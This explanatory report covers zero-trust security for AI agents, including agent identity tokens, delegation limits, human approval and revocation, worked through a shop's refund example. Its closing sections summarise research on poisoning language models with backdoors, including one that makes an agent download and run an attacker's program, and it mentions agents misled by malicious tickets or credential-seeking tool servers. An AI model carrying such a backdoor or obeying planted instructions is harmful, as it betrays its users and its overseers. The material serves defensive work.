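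The names of those tiers differ between accounts. Anthropic's post calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and so does the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*. Pomerium, which sells access control for agents, quotes a sentence from the guide that uses these names, so they are probably the guide's own. This is hard to confirm because the freely available copy contains only 8 of the 34 pages, according to jc-aiwiki, a website with notes on the guide. Because "Advanced" is the middle tier in one account and the top tier in the others, a customer whose supplier claims to meet it should ask for the list of controls.

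According to Pomerium, organisations at the lowest tier grant permissions by role and refuse everything else. Those at the middle tier also consider circumstances such as the time and the sensitivity of the data, and only those at the top tier reconsider permission at every action. Pomerium describes the top tier as aspirational for most organisations, whereas the six agencies recommend deciding on each action and don't limit this advice to the most advanced organisations. For tools that spend money or disclose data, the agencies' advice seems better. The shop's policy has nine rules, and a small firm could use it for refunds long before it had the other top-tier controls. An agent with hundreds of tools would need far more work.

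The guide's test for choosing a control is whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious. According to jc-aiwiki, the reason is that an attacker's agent can keep trying indefinitely and each attempt costs almost nothing. Expiring credentials and the absence of a network path therefore pass the test, while rate limits, unusual network ports and login codes sent by text message fail it.

Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that an attacker also has to pay for the text their agent processes. Suppose an attempt costs 10p and a successful one earns £45. If one attempt in 100 works, each success costs £10 and the attack is profitable. At one in 1,000, each success costs £100, so a thief loses money, although someone who wants to harm the shop may not care. Friction can still deter some attackers, but a defender should not assume that it will deter a determined one.

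The result of the test also depends on how the defender describes the attack. Provided the code works, the £1,000 daily limit makes it impossible to steal £5,000 in one day, but only tedious to steal it over several weeks. Likewise, a thief still has a few minutes to use an expiring credential. The test is helpful for comparing two controls against a particular loss, but it is a poor way to grade a control in general.

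The guide combines this test with least agency, an idea it takes from OWASP. Least agency limits access, as least privilege does, but also limits what each tool can do, how often and where. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to OWASP's agent-security initiative, explains it as giving an agent no more autonomy than the task needs. For example, an agent that queries a database should fill in a form with a few fields instead of writing its own commands. The shop's two-field form is an extreme case, because the model cannot suggest an amount.

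Both companies sell AI products, and Anthropic's post ends by inviting readers to start using its security product. They gain if customers conclude that the right controls make agents safe to deploy. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to the agencies' caution about which tasks to automate, but not to reject the controls, most of which are established security practice.

### When should a person decide?

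A policy can allow an action, refuse it or require a person's approval. Resilient Cyber distinguishes hard boundaries, which code enforces, from soft ones, which depend on the model's cooperation. It counts human approval as soft because many systems only instruct the model to ask before taking certain actions, and an attacker may persuade the model not to ask. In the shop's policy, the decision point holds the request, so the model cannot skip the approval. The six agencies also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

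Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an internal agent that tries to read a confidential strategy document. The employee using it works only on financial-services accounts in one region. BeyondCorp would allow the request because both the agent and the employee have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports. The newer policy requires a work assignment that matches the document, and this employee has none. The employee must first confirm that they wanted the agent to open the document, which could expose an agent acting on its own. The team that owns the document must then approve the request, which could expose an employee who is misusing the agent. If the employee fails these checks and a closer look at recent activity raises further concern, the system restricts their access.

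The decision point in this design includes an AI system on top of fixed rules. If the AI can only add checks, an attacker who fools it still can't do anything the fixed rules forbid. But Valente and Zalewski also expect it to waive some checks when behaviour looks normal, and an attacker who imitated normal behaviour could avoid those checks. Silverlock would rather limit what the agent can do, so that there is less to judge, though he thinks the two approaches are compatible.

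Asking a person about everything is also a poor safeguard. According to InfoQ, Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Critics call the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. The 93% figure doesn't prove that this happened, since most of the requests may have been harmless. To find out, a researcher would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approve. Still, someone who approves nearly every request is less likely to notice a harmful one.

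Anthropic responded by putting Claude Code in a sandbox so that it needs to ask for permission less often. The sandbox is a restricted environment that lets the agent change files in the project folder but blocks network access by default. The company reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, but this doesn't show that users judge the remaining prompts more carefully.

American officials disagreed at a conference on 21 October 2026 about whether a person must always be involved (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He preferred tools that have restricted privileges, are continuously monitored, and report back on the work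 they do.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "in the loop" means. A person who approves every database query and one who approves every decision to detain somebody are both in the loop, but only the first arrangement needs a large staff. Rojas's concern about resources is a strong argument against having people approve every step, but a much weaker one against having them approve the few actions that could seriously harm someone, because a report afterwards may come too late.

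OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), from another company that sells agents, has a useful way to find those actions, which is to work out the most serious result an agent can complete before another independent decision. For the shop's automatic refunds, that is £50 on an order, £100 for a customer and £1,000 in a day. The approval also has to come before the harm. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approving each reply controls what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way.

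Under the shop's policy, staff would review the 60 weekly claims above £50. If the other rules held back another 12, staff would review 72 a week, or about 14 per working day, compared with 60 a day if they had to approve every refund. With 14 a day, they would have time to look at the photographs and the customer's history.

### Delay, upkeep and wrongly refused work

Valente and Zalewski say they must prepare most of the information in advance because of strict limits on delay, but they publish no timings. If each check took 50 milliseconds, the shop's customer would never notice, but an agent that made 400 calls one after another would take 20 seconds longer. Waiting for a person can take hours, so the shop can probably save customers more time by sending fewer claims to staff than by speeding up the software.

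A central decision point can also fail. Silverlock argues that the system must then refuse requests, since otherwise an attacker could get around every rule by causing an outage. The six agencies similarly want agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to people. During an outage, all of the shop's 300 weekly claims would wait for staff until someone repaired the system. The shop could tolerate that for a day, but a hospital or a factory might need a fallback tested in advance.

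The rules need maintenance as products, tools and jobs change. Silverlock notes that policy writers may grant too much access to avoid support requests. The proposed remedy is a template for each type of task, so that the number of policies depends on the number of task types and not on how often agents run them. Software then compares each template with the log. If many successful runs never used a permission, the software suggests removing it, and if a refusal keeps interrupting legitimate work, it suggests a wider rule. A person must approve either change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used may exist for emergencies.

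Strict rules also block legitimate work. Silverlock concedes this about broad rules that cut an agent off from outside destinations after it reads protected data. If the approved agent keeps refusing ordinary tasks, employees may turn to unmonitored ones, which would create a different security problem. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) warns that employees do this when security leaders refuse requests to use agents.

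Neither *Beyond Zero* nor the joint guidance measures how often checks refuse legitimate actions, so each organisation has to measure this itself. The shop could run its policy on last year's refund claims and compare the results with what staff decided. If staff paid 58 of the 60 claims that rule 7 would have held back, the £100 limit is probably too low. The shop should also check the claims that staff refused but the policy would have paid automatically, because raising the limit would add to them.

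## How does an agent prove who it is and whose authority it carries?

The shop's refund policy depends on identifying the agent making a request and the customer it represents. If either identity is wrong, the shop can apply all nine rules correctly and still approve a request it should refuse.

People often merge three questions about a request like this: which program is asking, for whom it is acting, and what it may do in this task. In the cracked lunchbox case, the ticket software is acting for the customer who bought the lunchbox, and it may request one refund of up to £18. None of these answers determines the others. The software handles hundreds of customers a week, so identifying it doesn't show which customer this ticket is for. That customer may look at years of orders, but the software needs only one of them for this ticket.

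### Passwords and long-lived keys

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an employee's password or an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that both practices bring back weaknesses that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

When an agent logs in with an employee's password, the service identifies only the employee's account. It therefore cannot apply stricter rules to the agent, and the agent can do everything the employee is allowed to do. Running an agent on a laptop under the employee's own account has much the same effect, even if nobody gives the agent a password.

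An API key both identifies a program and grants its permissions, so anyone who has the key can use the service. NIST notes that these keys usually give broad access and that people leave them in configuration files and logs. A bearer token also works for whoever presents it. It can include limits on its use, but a thief can still use it within those limits. If a credential leaks at a random moment in its lifetime, the thief has on average half that lifetime to use it, which is six months for a one-year credential and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token.

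These credentials leave out most of the facts that a zero-trust check needs. The decision point still allows or denies each request, but it confirms only that somebody knows a secret. Withdrawing the agent's access also disrupts others, because a new password locks out the employee too, and a new key stops every program that used the old one.

NIST considers it more dangerous to give broad access to an agent than to a person, because an agent tries many routes to its goal at high speed. It may even find a forgotten credential and use it to get further.

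### What the log records

Suppose that Priya, who reviews the shop's larger refund claims, uses an agent to collect the evidence for ticket 9034. The agent reads order 7716, and the log could record this in two ways:

| Log field | The agent uses Priya's account | The agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Priya | Claims agent |
| Acting for | Blank | Priya |
| Task | Blank | Ticket 9034 |
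| Action | Read order 7716 | Read order 7716 |
| Permission | Everything a support worker may do | Read order 7716 until 10:07 |

The difference matters when the log also shows somebody reading order 2208, which has nothing to do with the ticket. With the shared account, the log can't show whether Priya was curious, the agent strayed from its task, or a thief used her password. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company, describes the same gap in government systems. If the agent had its own identity, the order database would have refused the request. Even if the database had allowed it, an investigator could see that the agent read the order and which ticket it was working on.

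A static key leaves a similar gap. In an example from SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key*, the log records that an agent's account called the expenses service, but not whose expense claim prompted the call.

Even the fuller log proves only that the agent was working under authority that came from Priya, not that she wanted it to read order 7716. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked NIST for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did. To record Priya's intention, the shop would have to save her instruction alongside the agent's actions.

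### From a running program to a usable token

The shop can answer the three questions with existing standards, in four steps.

**1. Identify the program.** SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program, or workload, its own cryptographic identity. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks the machine and then the program, for example by looking at the program's user account and software image. If these match an entry the shop's engineers registered, SPIRE gives the program a short-lived certificate or signed token and renews it automatically, so nobody has to store a password in the program's settings.

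This check identifies the software, but a program that passes may still contain a model that has just read a malicious ticket. It also doesn't show which model version an outside supplier is running, so the shop's rule about new versions needs a separate check.

**2. Naming the customer as well.** OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues the tokens that grant this access. In an extension called token exchange, the ticket software sends this server both the customer's login token and its own SPIFFE credential. The server checks both and returns a new token that names the customer as the subject and the software as the actor.

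The shop must configure this carefully, because the extension also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the customer. The refund gateway then can't detect that an agent is involved, which is the same problem that shared passwords cause. A supplier's claim that its product "supports token exchange" therefore doesn't establish that the new token will identify the agent. Cloud companies sell ready-made versions of the exchange. In one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the token includes the user's details, so other services can apply that user's permissions without the agent ever holding the user's credentials.

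**3. The server limits the token.** It restricts the token to one audience (the service that should accept it) and a scope (a named permission), and sets an expiry time.

**4. Tying the token to a key** Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token useless without its key. The ticket software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the software signs a fresh statement with the private key. The statement includes the time, the address the software is calling and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't sign the statement without the private key.

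For the lunchbox, the finished token contains these fields:

| Field | Value | What the refund gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The shop's authorisation server | Checks the token's signature against that server's public key |
| Subject (`sub`) | Customer 4127 | Passes this to the policy, which requires the order to be the customer's own |
| Actor (`act`) | Ticket software | Passes this to the policy, which checks the approved list |
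| Audience (`aud`) | Refund gateway | Refuses a token intended for any other service |
| Scope (`scope`) | Request a refund | Refuses any other kind of action |
| Issued and expires (`iat`, `exp`) | 10:02 and 10:07 | Refuses the token after 10:07 |
| Token number (`jti`) | A unique number | Records it, so that staff can match the refund to the token |
| Confirmation (`cnf`) | Fingerprint of the software's public key | Checks the signed statement that came with the request |

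The token's scope is "request a refund" because the customer has no authority to issue one. The token lets the request through to the shop's policy check, which may still reject it.

DPoP doesn't help if an attacker takes over the ticket software, because the attacker can then make it sign any request. The signed statement also leaves out the request's contents, such as the amount, so the gateway still needs an encrypted connection and must freeze those details before asking for a decision.

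A stolen signing key is worse, because its holder can forge tokens with any value in any field. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* describes how foreign hackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one American agency. The shop should therefore guard its authorisation server at least as well as its payment credentials.

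### Passing authority down a chain of agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. The safe rule is that an agent passes on only permissions that it holds and that the subtask needs, so authority never grows from one agent to the next.

On ticket 9034, a customer says an £80 coffee machine never arrived. Priya asks the claims agent to investigate. It asks an evidence agent to find out whether the parcel was delivered, and the evidence agent asks a courier agent for the delivery record.

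| Agent | What its delegator holds | What the template for its subtask lists | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Priya can read every order, refund history and delivery record, and approve refunds up to £500 | Order 7716, its delivery record and the customer's refund history | Those three records |
| Evidence agent | The claims agent's three records | Order 7716, its delivery record and all orders to the same street | Order 7716 and its delivery record |
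| Courier agent | The evidence agent's two records | The delivery record and the power to change a delivery address | The delivery record |

The rule removes Priya's power to approve refunds because the investigation doesn't need it, although she could have passed it on. It also removes the extra permissions in the other two templates, because the agents above them don't hold those permissions and so can't pass them on. If a malicious note in the delivery record misleads the courier agent, the agent's token still lets it read only that record.

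The authorisation server has to apply the rule at each exchange, because a misled agent might give away everything it holds. The token exchange standard lets the server decide what to put in each new token, so the shop must configure it to shrink authority. The new token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard that list is only for the record, and access decisions depend on the current actor.

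People should write the templates too. If agents stated their own needs, a misled one could claim to need everything its delegator holds, and the intersection would remove nothing.

The rule covers permissions but not what happens to the data afterwards. Each agent reports back to the one above, so the claims agent ends up with everything the others found. A delivery record might include the name of the neighbour who signed for the parcel, which few people would think of as part of the permission. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer.

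The Rich Authorization Requests specification makes the passing of authority more exact by replacing a broad scope with a structured description of the permission. The lunchbox token could contain "refund item 2 on ticket 8812, at most £18, to the original card" instead of "request a refund". The gateway could then reject a request for £180 even if the order database had the wrong price. However, the shop has to define these fields and program every service to read them.

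When a request enters the shop's systems, a service at the entrance creates a Transaction Token, a short-lived signed record of the customer, the ticket and the purpose, which the internal services pass along. If the ticket software requests a refund for customer 4127 but a fault in the gateway records it against customer 4172, each service can check what it received against the signed original. According to NIST, the specification's developers are also looking at how to carry this context through chains of people and agents, so that each passes on less authority than it received.

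### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI software to find and use outside tools and data. As Booth and colleagues explain, it uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, a revision that brings OAuth's later security advice into one document. In the protocol's November 2025 edition, an agent connects to a remote tool server like this:

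1. The agent's software calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses and says where to find out which authorisation server it accepts.
2. The software sends the user's browser to that authorisation server.
3. The user logs in there and approves the permissions, so the agent never sees the password.
4. The software exchanges a one-time code for an access token and names the tool server as the audience.
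5. The software sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks that the token was meant for it.

If a later action needs a wider permission, the tool server can refuse it and identify the missing scope, and the software then prompts the user again. The tool server must not forward the user's token to another service. It has to obtain a separate one, which prevents a token for the shop's calendar from reaching the shop's payment provider.

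However, authorisation in MCP is optional. A tool server that runs on the user's own machine usually takes its credentials from the local environment, and these are often the long-lived keys that NIST warns about. The basic procedure also doesn't require DPoP. The token identifies the software that connected, which may run many agents, so a team that wants it to identify a particular agent has to add that itself. These details may change in later editions, so a team should check the edition that its tools support.

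Another MCP feature, elicitation, lets a tool server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST is concerned that an agent could obtain a user's credentials this way and then impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a malicious server can still ask for it.

### The NCCoE project and the state of the standards

The February concept paper proposed demonstrating how companies could apply identity standards to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. It suggested three uses: helping staff with everyday work, analysing security information, and developing and releasing software. Many of its questions remain difficult, such as how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need.

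The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session on the project. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately asked for advice on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson wanted agents to have unique credentials, narrow permissions and access that an organisation can revoke at machine speed. They considered NIST's existing digital identity guidelines a sound but incomplete basis for this. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in such measures. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, was more cautious, telling NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems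 that are still maturing.

In September, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration for software development. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles for companies and consumers. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

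The NCCoE was still asking for comments in mid-November 2026. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the responses to the concept paper, but a draft project description is still to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The project is due to end with a practice guide containing example systems and build details. Until the guide is published, teams have good principles from NIST but no tested design to copy.

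NIST also concedes, according to Biometric Update, that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The main specifications are at very different stages:

| Specification | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program limited access without a password | Finished |
| OAuth token exchange | Names the user and the agent in one token | Finished |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail | Finished |
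| DPoP | Ties a token to a key | Finished |
| SPIFFE | Identifies a running program | Published and in use |
| MCP | Connects agents to tools | In use, with successive dated editions |
| OAuth 2.1 | Consolidates OAuth's security rules | Draft in February 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry a request's context between services | In development in August 2026 |
| WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) | Extends program identity across systems | Emerging in August 2026 |
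| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets one organisation's login system vouch for a user to another's | Emerging in August 2026 |
| FIDO's work on agents | Ties an agent's credential to a consumer's identity | Early in August 2026 |

NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September. MeriTalk reports that the final version focuses more on results and less on prescribed methods for protecting signing keys, and briefly covers AI.

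The finished specifications cover everything in the lunchbox example except passing context between internal services. The unfinished ones mostly concern agents that cross from one organisation to another, so a company that controls its own agents and services has little reason to wait for them.

### Agents from other organisations

If the courier agent belongs to the delivery company, the company's systems won't accept the shop's token until the company agrees to trust the shop's authorisation server. The two firms also have to agree on what each permission means. Even then, the shop can limit what it sends, but it can't see whether the courier agent passes the request to a fourth agent with wider access. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may act for several parties within one task, in which case a token naming only one user would be misleading.

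The NCCoE left external agents from untrusted sources out of its initial effort. For now, the shop can avoid most of the problem by not delegating. Its own software can request the status of one parcel from the courier, as it would have before anyone used agents, and the courier doesn't need to know about Priya or her permissions.

Consumers' agents are harder to avoid, because the shop doesn't choose them. A customer might give a shopping assistant their password and tell it to return a kettle. The shop sees an ordinary login and may have no way to tell that an agent is using it. The shop's refund limits still work, because they apply to the customer's account whoever is using it. But if the assistant sends back the wrong item, the shop can't tell from its log whose mistake it was.

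The shop could offer agents a separate login that permits only returns. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one, so this login would have to take less effort than pasting in a password. The shop would also have to avoid penalizing agents for identifying themselves. If it made them wait longer for refunds, customers would soon go back to sharing passwords.

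### Stopping an agent during a task

A service can usually check a token's signature without contacting the authorisation server. This makes the check fast, but the service can keep accepting the token after security staff have revoked the agent's permission. If they revoke it just after the server issues a five-minute token, an agent making 20 calls a second could still make almost 6,000 calls before the token expires.

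Shorter lifetimes reduce that number but make agents renew their tokens more often. The service can also check every request with the authorisation server, which adds the same delay and risk of outages as a central decision point. A third option is for the authorisation server to notify every service when it revokes a token, but this works only if the services receive the notice and act on it. The final NIST guidelines include references on both revocation and sharing such signals. For refunds, the shop can check every request with almost no added delay or risk of outages, because the gateway already checks with the decision point every time.

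Cancelling access is even harder when one agent delegates to another. Suppose Priya cancels the coffee-machine investigation at 10:03. The claims agent's token stops working, but the courier agent has a separate token that may last until 10:07. To cancel the whole chain, the authorisation server needs a record of which tokens came from which. It should also never let a token outlast the one from which it was derived.

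Revocation can also leave a task half finished. If the shop cuts off an agent after a refund but before the software updates the stock records, the money has gone and the records are wrong. The agent can no longer correct them, so a person or a separate program needs permission to finish or reverse the work. The shop should set up that permission in advance, because otherwise staff may hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent for fear of leaving its work half done.

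## How does zero trust apply to training data, model weights and pipelines?

If someone replaced the shop's model overnight, the ticket software would still have a valid credential, and the refund gateway would process its requests as usual. So the shop also has to check the model itself, as well as the data and software used to produce it.

A company that trains models usually passes them through a chain of internal systems, and each accepts whatever the previous one sends. Under zero trust, each system checks what it receives.

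Suppose the shop approves the analyst's plan to train a model on past tickets. The analyst downloads a small open-weight model, whose publisher lets anyone copy the weights, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on 20,000 tickets that staff have checked and stripped of addresses. The training job saves the result as a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. A registry stores the checkpoints that the shop might use, and a serving system loads one and runs it. Other programs send their requests to the serving system's network address, called an endpoint.

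| Handover | What people usually take on trust | What the receiving system could check | Who should hold permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside source to dataset | The download is what the publisher released | The publisher's signature, the source and the date | The data custodian approves each source |
| Dataset to training job | Nobody has changed the files since staff reviewed them | A signed list of the approved files | The job can read the dataset but not change it |
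| Training job to checkpoint | The checkpoint came from the approved code and data | A record of the run, signed by the training platform | Only the job can write a checkpoint, and nobody can overwrite one |
| Checkpoint to registry | The test results belong to this checkpoint | Whether the tested files match the submitted ones | Somebody other than the analyst approves the entry |
| Registry to serving system | The entry marked "latest" is the right one | The signature, the signer and the approved version | The release manager chooses the version |
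| Serving system to endpoint | Anyone with a valid key is an ordinary user | The user, the purpose and the number of requests | Separate people or programs may query, fine-tune and replace the model |

The last column separates duties so that no one person can take a model from raw data to customers. The analyst writes the training code but can't approve the dataset or the release. Even a small firm can manage this with two people. The programs need their own permissions, and they can authenticate with the same kind of short-lived workload credentials that the ticket software uses.

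The shop should sign its tickets only after staff have removed the addresses and labelled each complaint with its correct reason. Otherwise the signatures would leave those labels unprotected, as in Mauri and Damiani's example of an energy company.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. To sign a file digitally, someone processes its hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

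Together they protect the shop's checkpoint like this:

1. The training job finishes on Tuesday and saves the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The training platform calculates a hash for each file. The hash of the weights starts with 7c1e.
2. The platform lists the three files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it with a key that the analyst can't use.
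3. That night, an intruder alters the weights so that any message containing a certain phrase counts as a request to refund a broken item.
4. On Wednesday the serving system calculates the hashes again. The hash of the weights now starts with e90b, so the system refuses the checkpoint, keeps running the previous model and alerts the security specialist.

The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match. If they signed the altered manifest with their own key, the new signature would be mathematically valid, so the serving system also has to check who signed it. The command in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, an announcement from the free signing-tool project Sigstore, therefore takes the signer's expected identity as an input.

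The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version on 4 April 2025. The format works with models of any type or size. OpenSSF explains that one signature covers the whole manifest, which can include datasets as well as weights. HiddenLayer reports that two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the format.

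A signature shows who vouched for a set of files, but not how they were made. The shop also needs provenance, which is a record of how the files were produced. The usual framework for this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project. Its first build level requires that the record exist. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the people whose code it runs.

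SLSA was designed for ordinary software, so the shop would have to add the training settings and the hashes of the dataset and base model. Provenance is also harder to confirm for a model. An engineer who doubts a software record can often rebuild the program and compare the files, but retraining a model on the same data often produces slightly different weights.

Signing leaves other gaps. Last year's model still has a valid signature even if the shop has since found a serious flaw in it, so the serving system needs its own record of which version to run. More importantly, a model trained on poisoned data can be correctly signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but this is true only if the attacker changes a dataset after its curator signs it.

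### Why the checks must start before training

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into training data. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a huge amount of text, which suggested that large models were relatively safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers) from scratch, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500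 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They found a similar pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, though further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or an agent.

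Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models did as well on them as clean ones.

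The 92.7% figure doesn't show that 250 documents can take over an agent, because a poison rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective trigger at that level. They also tested only one fixed command and no model above 4 billion parameters. But the results are strong evidence that a developer can't count on clean post-training to remove a backdoor.

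*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but it left their backdoor almost unchanged. One possible reason is that the first backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which this data directly discourages, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor involved a computer command that the data hardly covers. Another is that they planted theirs much earlier in training.

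Detecting a backdoor afterwards is also difficult. *ToxScreen* (2026) studies the case where a checker has a model's weights but not its training data, which is the shop's position with the model it downloaded. Analysing the weights helped reduce false detections of triggers, but the method assumes the checker already knows what kind of attack to look for.

### What the joint guidance asks for

*AI Data Security*, which America's NSA wrote with the FBI, CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, came out in May 2025, before most of these results. It explains how poisoned data can enter public datasets. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and change its contents. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of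 its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made and get them into it before anyone corrects them.

A curator can counter the first attack by publishing a hash of every item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying the site at unpredictable times or holding edits for review. Neither remedy works for text collected from the open web, which has no curator and no original version to compare it with. For that text, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, and they advise organisations that can't examine web data properly not to use it.

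The guidance for data an organisation already holds resembles zero trust. The organisation signs the dataset when it arrives, anyone who revises it signs the change, and a ledger that nobody can rewrite records the history. The training system checks the database's certificate before each run and stops if the check fails. If the shop later learns that one batch of tickets contains false complaints, it can use this history to find the models trained on that batch and avoid retraining the others.

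Two other recommendations now look weaker. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. In their fine-tuning tests, even 100 times as much clean data made little difference. The agencies also say that sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely than gradual ones to indicate an attack, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

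The shop has an advantage over the developers of large models because its staff can read all 20,000 tickets. Reading them protects the fine-tuning, but it can't reveal what the publisher put into the base model.

### Keeping the weights secret

Hashes and signatures reveal changes, but they don't stop a thief from copying the weights and using the model without the owner's limits or monitoring. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and set out five security levels for companies with the most advanced models. The first level should stop amateurs, and each later level adds to those below it. Irregular, a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary of the same name.

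| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Stage in CISA's zero trust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic criminals | Keep all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems | Initial |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Require more than one person to approve sensitive access, and let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Advanced |
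| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave, and require SLSA Level 3 for all software | Optimal |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store the weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model | Optimal |

A company reaches the highest stage of zero trust at level 4, so RAND evidently doesn't consider zero trust enough against the strongest attackers. Level 5 adds much stricter isolation, in effect a very strong perimeter. RAND judged level 5 impossible in 2024, and the newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a group still trying to turn it into a standard companies could adopt. Developers may be well short of even the lower levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, they sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

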